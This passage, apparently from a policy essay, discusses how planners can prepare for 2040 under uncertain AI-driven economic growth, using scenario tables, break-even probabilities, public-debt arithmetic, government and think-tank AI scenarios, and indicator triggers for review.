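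The latest climate scenarios no longer include a world without climate policy. RealClimate (2026) argues that such baselines made sense at first but no longer do, because governments have acted. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that the new medium scenario keeps 2025 policies in place and leads to 2.9°C of warming by 2100. Its designers call it a benchmark and warn against treating it as the most likely outcome. An economic baseline without AI is becoming just as unrealistic, because investment, share prices and electricity demand already depend on AI.

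### Why neither the median nor the mean is enough

Suppose, for illustration, that a planner gives an 80% chance to ordinary growth (which would make the world economy 1.5 times today's size in 2040), a 15% chance to growth of 6% a year, and a 5% chance to growth of 30% a year.

| Scenario | Probability | GWP in 2040 (2025 = 1) | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth, about 2.7% a year | 80% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
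| 6% a year | 15% | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 30% a year | 5% | 51 | 2.6 |

The median outcome is 1.5, but the mean is about 4. More than 60% of the mean comes from the least likely scenario, 30% growth, so the mean depends on a probability that nobody knows well. The mean falls to 2.1 if the chance of 30% growth is 1%, and rises to 6.6 if it is 10%, with the chance of ordinary growth adjusted to make up the difference. Planners can't determine from past growth which probability is right.

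No scenario in the table has an economy four times today's size. A port built for four times today's trade would be more than 60% empty under ordinary growth and far too small under explosive growth. Averaging the growth rates instead of the final sizes gives 4.6% a year and an economy only twice today's size, so "expected growth" is ambiguous.

The median has the opposite problem, because it doesn't reflect what is in the tails. If the planner still gave ordinary growth 80% but the other 20% consisted of slumps and wars instead of booms, the median would still be 1.5.

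Planners can learn more by comparing how each decision turns out in each scenario. Suppose the port's owners build for ordinary growth but could also buy the land next door for $5 million. If growth reached 6% and they had to expand, owning the land would save them $60 million. The purchase is worthwhile if the chance of needing the land is above 5/60, or about 8%. The owners don't have to know whether the chance is 12% or 20%, because buying is worthwhile at either. A break-even probability like this is often easier to use than a full forecast.

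### The case against giving improbable scenarios much weight

Explosive growth would make some of today's preparations unnecessary. Retirement savings, for example, would matter much less in a world 51 times richer. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, and population is the same in every scenario. If a planner weights each scenario by both its probability and the value of an extra dollar, ordinary growth gets 89% of the weight, 6% growth gets 10% and explosive growth gets about 0.2%. Explosive growth therefore hardly matters for decisions about saving, even though it dominates the mean.

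This result depends on savers sharing in the gains. A worker whose wages collapsed while shareholders became rich would need savings even more. A pension fund should therefore worry more about who would receive the income from explosive growth than about whether such growth might happen.

Giving weight to huge outcomes also lets the most extreme one dominate. At 50% growth a year, the economy would be 438 times today's size after 15 years. A 1% chance of that would add more to the mean than all three scenarios in the table combined. Someone could always propose a larger number with a smaller probability, and there would be no evidence to settle the argument.

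A planner can limit this problem by setting a minimum probability. Sarofim and colleagues suggest 1% for a high-end climate scenario, but accept that others might choose differently. They note that nuclear safety experts recommended keeping the risk of a large early release of radiation to one in a million a year, while some people leave their umbrella at home when the chance of rain is below 10%. The right threshold depends on how bad the harm would be and how much it would cost to prevent. A 5% chance of explosive growth may justify buying spare land but can't justify cancelling a pension scheme. A disaster deserves much more attention than an equally likely boom, because a large loss usually hurts people more than an equally large gain helps them.

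### An example with public debt

A government's debt ratio is its debt divided by GDP. Its primary deficit is the amount by which spending exceeds revenue before interest payments. If there is no primary deficit, *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is real growth:

debt ratio after 15 years = starting ratio × ((1 + *r*) / (1 + *g*))^15

The table starts from a debt ratio of 100%. It assumes that the government pays the same interest rate on all its debt.

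| Growth, % a year | Real interest rate, % | Debt ratio after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 116% |
| 1.7 | 2.0 | 105% |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 93% |
| 2.5 | 2.8 | 104% |
| 30 | 2.0 | 3% |
| 30 | 31 | 112% |

Growth of 1.7% is close to official projections for the United States in the late 2030s, and 2.5% is the median economist's forecast. If interest rates stay the same, the debt ratio ends 12 percentage points lower at the higher growth rate. But faster growth may raise interest rates, as the Ramsey formula implies. If the interest rate rises by as much as growth does, almost all the benefit disappears. In the last row, which uses the rate from that formula, the debt ratio ends higher than it started even with explosive growth.

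Governments would pay the higher rate only on new borrowing. A government that had already sold 30-year bonds at a fixed rate would gain from a growth surge, because its tax revenue would rise while its payments on those bonds stayed the same. Long-term borrowing therefore protects a government against higher rates, although it usually costs more than short-term borrowing.

A primary deficit of 1% of GDP every year would add about 15 points to the debt-to-GDP ratio by 2040, more than enough to cancel the gain from 2.5% growth. A cautious finance ministry should therefore test its plans against growth of about 1%. An electricity company might instead test for fast growth, because shortages can cost much more than spare capacity.

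### How governments plan with several AI scenarios

Some governments and institutes now use several AI scenarios instead of one baseline. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five scenarios.

| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | Effect on the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Minimal gain; job losses in certain sectors |
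| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Modest gain; considerable job losses |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Boom; many new kinds of job |
| Transformation Economy | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Widespread job losses; most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Substantial growth; widespread job losses |

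Only the Take-Off scenario includes anything close to superintelligence. An official who ruled out superintelligence would still have most of the planning to do, because the economy in the other four scenarios ranges from almost unchanged to booming.

The scenarios leave out any new action by the British government. Officials can therefore add a policy to each one and see what difference it makes, which is how the OECD uses its baseline. The Government Office for Science also recommends the scenarios for contingency planning and early warning. They stop in 2030, so a department planning for 2040 has to extend them itself.

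The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, also has five scenarios, each with two possible endings, that range from a plateau in AI progress to an intelligence explosion. CFG's *The future of AI* argues that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because even today's AI would change work and institutions if it spread widely enough. But that claim is about society in general, and AI could change many jobs while leaving GDP growth near its trend, as computers did.

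CFG built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 possible combinations of answers. It discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It also left out futures in which powerful open AI models spread without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. The five scenarios are therefore not a representative sample of possible futures, so it would be a mistake to give each a 20% chance. The 90th percentile in the RCP8.5 dispute is similarly misleading because it was a rank among published scenarios, which nobody had designed to be equally likely.

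Neither organisation gives probabilities. The Government Office for Science treats them as outside the scope of its work and argues that calculating them can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. Van Vuuren and colleagues don't give odds for climate scenarios either, because doing so requires subjective judgements that researchers don't widely share. Publishing odds could also lead officials to read only the most likely scenario.

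But officials still have to decide how much to spend on preparing for each scenario. A department that spends nothing on Take-Off has in effect judged that it is too unlikely or that preparation wouldn't help. It would be better to write that judgement down so that others can challenge it. Karger's survey, in which economists gave odds for three AI scenarios, shows that experts can provide rough estimates, though the odds for slow progress already look too high. Planners can compare a range of such estimates with the break-even probability for each decision.

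### A method for planning to 2040

Planners can first sort their decisions by how long they last and how hard they are to reverse. A government can correct even an expensive mistake in next year's budget the following year, while a power line may stand for fifty years.

| Decision | Lasts about | Reversible? | Growth that would cause problems | Cheap protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | 1 year | Yes | Slower | A small reserve |
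| Office lease | 10 years | Partly | Either, as staffing needs change | A break clause |
| Training for a profession | 40 years | Partly | Faster, if AI takes over the work | Broader courses and later specialisation |
| Power line | 50 years | No | Either | A route with room for a second line |
| Pension promise | 50 years | Hardly | Slower | Benefits that adjust to wages and life expectancy |

For short-lived decisions, the baseline is usually enough. Planners should test longer-lived decisions against at least one slower and one much faster path. A reasonable slow case would be a 2040 GWP of 1.3 times the 2025 level, which is near the bottom of the range for ordinary growth, and a reasonable fast case would be 2.4 times. Long-lived decisions that are also irreversible are worth testing against 30% annual growth too. A plan doesn't have to be the best one in every case, but it shouldn't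 fail badly in any reasonably likely case.

The next step is to choose indicators that would show which path the world is on. GDP growth is a late signal, because even machine labour that doubles every year hardly affects the total at first, and official statistics take time to confirm a change. CFG's definitions include some earlier signals with measurable thresholds, which planners could use as triggers, although CFG wrote them to distinguish between futures. The other trigger levels in the table are judgements.

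| Indicator | Recent level | Prepare for faster growth if | Prepare for slower growth if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in US output per hour | 1.8% a year over the past decade | Above 3% for two years | Below 1% for two years |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | About 1.7-fold at Anthropic | 3-fold (CFG) | It stays flat for two years |
| US unemployment caused by AI | Little sign of any | Up 5 percentage points (CFG) | No clear level |
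| Electricity use by data centres | 415 TWh in 2024 | 945 TWh well before 2030 | It stops growing |

The number of users would be a poor trigger, because the world has already passed the level that CFG counts as fast adoption, more than a billion weekly users, with little effect on growth. Unemployment is also hard to interpret, because an ordinary recession can raise it by several percentage points.

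A planner who acts on a signal from any single indicator will respond to many false alarms. If a planner watches five indicators, and each has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41%. Waiting until two indicators agree cuts this to about 8% if the errors are independent. AI indicators often move together, so the real figure would be higher. Planners can take cheap measures, such as reserving land, after one signal, but should wait for more signals before taking expensive ones.

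Planners should also review the plan on set dates, even if nothing has crossed a threshold. The climate scenario RCP8.5 remained in use for 15 years, as long as the period from 2025 to 2040. Its successors used data up to 2015, so several of the years they projected had already passed when the IPCC published its main findings in 2021. AI scenarios go out of date faster. CFG finished its set in April 2025, and in its plateau scenario, progress in AI's abilities has largely levelled off by late 2026. But AI kept improving quickly. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that AI could complete software tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, succeeding around 50% of the time. The office replaced its first AI scenarios 14 months after publishing them.

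A yearly review of the AI assumptions therefore seems sensible. The OECD's cycle of two or three years is frequent enough for assumptions about population and ordinary growth. Planners should decide in advance what they will do when each trigger is met, such as ordering the second power line or borrowing for longer terms, because it is easy to find reasons to wait once a plan is under way.
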